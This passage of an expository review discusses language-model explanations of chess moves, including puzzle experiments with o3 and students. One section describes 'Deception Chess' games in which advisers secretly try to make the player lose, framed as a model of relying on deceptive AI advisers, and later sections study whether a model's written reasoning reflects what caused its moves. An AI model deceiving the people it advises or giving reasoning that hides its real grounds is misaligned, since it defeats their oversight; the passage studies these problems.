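They first cut the tree down, keeping only Stockfish's best move at each of the player's turns and the three best replies at each of the opponent's. In a puzzle of five plies, this leaves one first move, three replies, three answers, nine further replies and nine further answers, or 25 moves. Keeping about 35 replies at each of the opponent's turns would leave around 2,500. A language model then describes the smaller tree, with the instruction to keep the text "short and sweet".

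A player who follows such a description may do well only if the opponent plays the expected moves. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with noughts and crosses. In their example, the player moves second, wins or blocks whenever possible, and otherwise prefers the centre, then a corner. This strategy draws against an opponent who starts in the centre, but can lose to one whose first two moves are opposite corners. In the chess test, a program therefore tries three replies at each of the opponent's turns, gets the player's answer to each, and continues with the line that has gone worst for the player. The final score is Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning.

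They ran most of the tests with language models as players. One was o3, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, a weaker chess player. These are the average scores on 100 Lichess puzzles:

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the board | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| A list of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| A description of the tree by o3 | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The description after o3 had revised it | 0.851 | 0.654 |
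| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own moves, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The concepts were accurate labels from Lichess, such as "fork", but they did not help o3 and helped the weaker player much less than a description of the tree did. When o3 turned the labels into a description without seeing the tree, the weaker player's score rose to 0.475. Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added moves of its own, and these were sometimes wrong.

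The description did nearly as well as the tree, and it stays readable as the tree grows. In one three-ply puzzle, going from one reply to five expanded the tree from 3 moves to 11, while o3's text only about doubled in length. With six replies, some trees were too large for o3 to read.

Revision helped only when the model writing the description was good enough at chess. A second copy of the model criticised each description, and the first copy then revised it. With o3 as the player, this raised the score for o3's descriptions from 0.813 to 0.851 but lowered the score for gpt-oss-120b's from 0.795 to 0.678. In one puzzle, gpt-oss-120b correctly described Black as winning in its first version, but after three rounds of revision it wrote a long analysis that described Black's position as lost.

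Good advice could also contain false statements. In the same puzzle, o3 advised Black to take the rook on d6 with the king and listed the right answer to each of White's three main replies, but it called the rook a knight. ACT-Eval would count this as an error. A player who followed the text would still make every move correctly, but the text would mislead someone using it to understand the position.

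### Thirty students with written advice

Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students. Most reported a Chess.com rating, and all of these ratings were below 2000. Each student played 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. They had no advice for ten puzzles, the book's solution for another ten, and o3's description of the tree for the remaining ten. The researchers rotated the puzzles between groups of students so that no kind of advice always went with the easier ones.

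| Opponent's play | No advice | Book's solution | o3's description | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Worst of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of advice helped. Students scored higher with the machine-written advice on the main line, but higher with the human-written advice when the opponent could leave that line. The second result is surprising, because o3 had access to the three replies used in the test, while the book often explains only one line. But the differences were only 0.031 and 0.018, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.12 or 0.13 in the scores. With 30 students, either difference could easily be due to chance.

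If the difference is real, one puzzle suggests a possible reason for it. White's queen takes a knight on d5, and if Black's queen takes back, a white knight gives check on c7 while attacking the queen, a fork that wins the queen back. The book explains this idea in one sentence. The text by o3 is longer, covers other replies, and wrongly calls the knight on d5 a pawn. One student noticed errors of this sort, and Cui and colleagues think such errors can lead players to a wrong move. A reader who understands the fork may also find it easier to handle a reply than one who has to look the reply up in a list.

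The language models were an imperfect substitute for the students. When the opponent could leave the main line, o3 played better with its own description (0.619) than with the book's (0.588), while the students did slightly better with the book's. On the main line, o3 reached the best possible score with its own description.

The study shows that written advice can help people with the puzzle they are working on. The students kept the text on the screen while they played, and it usually contained the winning move. A list of moves might have helped as much, and nobody tested whether the students later played better without the text. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions were given new puzzles afterwards, but they had received no explanations in words. An experiment on instruction would need to give some students moves with written reasons and others the same moves without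 reasons, then test everyone on new positions without help.

### Advice from people who want the player to lose

The students in Cui and colleagues' study had no reason to suspect the advice. A LessWrong user organised two informal games that put players in a harder situation. In these games, which Zane (2023) began to describe in *Deception Chess*, a player faces a computer with the help of three stronger players. One of them gives honest advice, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. The games were meant to imitate the situation of someone who has to rely on AI advisers without being able to check their reasoning.

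In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The player won without working out whom to trust. At the end, he was 70 percent confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. Zane, the actual honest adviser, had at one point recommended a queen move that was worse than a deceiver's suggestion. Later he recommended giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, which was good advice but looked so suspicious that the player chose something else.

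The player in the second game was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900. They couldn't discuss lines of more than a move or two with him, so they argued mostly from general principles, which the honest adviser found made his suggestions harder to defend. Near the end, with time running out, a deceiver recommended taking a rook. The honest adviser called this a terrible blunder, but the player took the rook and lost his queen.

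The two games illustrate why a justification should consist of steps that its reader can check. The beginner could follow a general principle but couldn't tell whether it applied to the position. Two games are too few to show how often such advice succeeds, and the second player also struggled with chess notation.

### Looking for the cause of a move

A comment can be true, or give useful advice, without naming what made a program choose its move. In a clear example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a language model trained on chess considers moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then answers with a move from b2 to b3, which its reasoning never mentions.

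*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the chosen move. GPT-4.1-mini chose moves in 200 endgame puzzles, only about 8 percent of them correct, and explained its choices. The researcher then removed direct mentions of the move and had language models guess it from the position and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini identified its own move in 38 to 40 percent of cases, while Llama and Qwen identified it in only 6 to 10 percent. GPT-4.1-mini may have scored higher simply because it tended to pick the same move again when it saw the same board.

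A comparison on 50 of the puzzles supports this suspicion. Llama guessed the move in 4.7 percent of cases from the board alone, 7.3 percent with the explanation edited to remove the move, and 68 percent when the explanation still named it. Qwen's results had the same pattern. Without the move itself, the explanation did very little to distinguish it from the others. In pawn and rook endings, explanations that mentioned a typical idea, such as a passed pawn, made GPT-4.1-mini's move easier to guess, but the solutions with such explanations were hardly more likely to be correct.

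Written explanations can influence a model's choice of move even when they have nothing to do with the position. When another Qwen model received a short explanation from a different puzzle, the correct move was among its top three in 26 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent when it saw only the board. The study does not show what produced GPT-4.1-mini's own moves, because it tested how other models, or GPT-4.1-mini on a later run, responded to the finished text.

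Some chess models reason in internal numbers, so there are no words to compare with the move. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) ran the same causal tests on such a model before and after reinforcement learning, which reduced illegal moves and stopped the model from announcing false checkmates. The paper argues that the model's weights matter more than its internal scratchpad. If the same is true of models that reason in words, reading their reasoning would not reveal what training had changed.

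To test an explanation of an engine's move, researchers would have to change what the engine relied on and see whether the explanation changed accordingly. The mate in one that Leela's network rated at 28.8 percent would be a good starting point, because researchers already know that information about White's pawn on g2 lowered that rating. A commentator connected to the network would first explain why the network preferred the pawn capture. The researchers would then remove the g2 information from the network's activations, leaving the position on the board unchanged, and ask again. As a control, they would also need to remove information that has no effect on the move and check that the explanation stays the same.

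If altering a position changes both the program's preferred move and the explanation, this does not show that the explanation is true, because a commentator that invents a good reason for any move would also write something different. The most informative positions are therefore those in which the preferred move stays the same but one of the reasons for it no longer affects the choice. If the text still gives that reason, it is not a causal account.

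No published test of this kind for game commentary has turned up so far. In the closest experiment, Harini and colleagues scrambled LLAMIA's extra tokens, and its scores fell. LLAMIA's output therefore depends on Leela's activations, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reasons LLAMIA gives are what determined Leela's moves. Bhaskar and colleagues did not alter the activations when they compared QUEEN's moves with Leela's.

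Such a test could also use the puzzles in which Leela finds a winning sacrifice and then rejects it. Reducing a late layer's weight on the opponent's threats often brings the sacrifice back, so a commentator that reports the causes of a move should cite those threats before the change but not after it.
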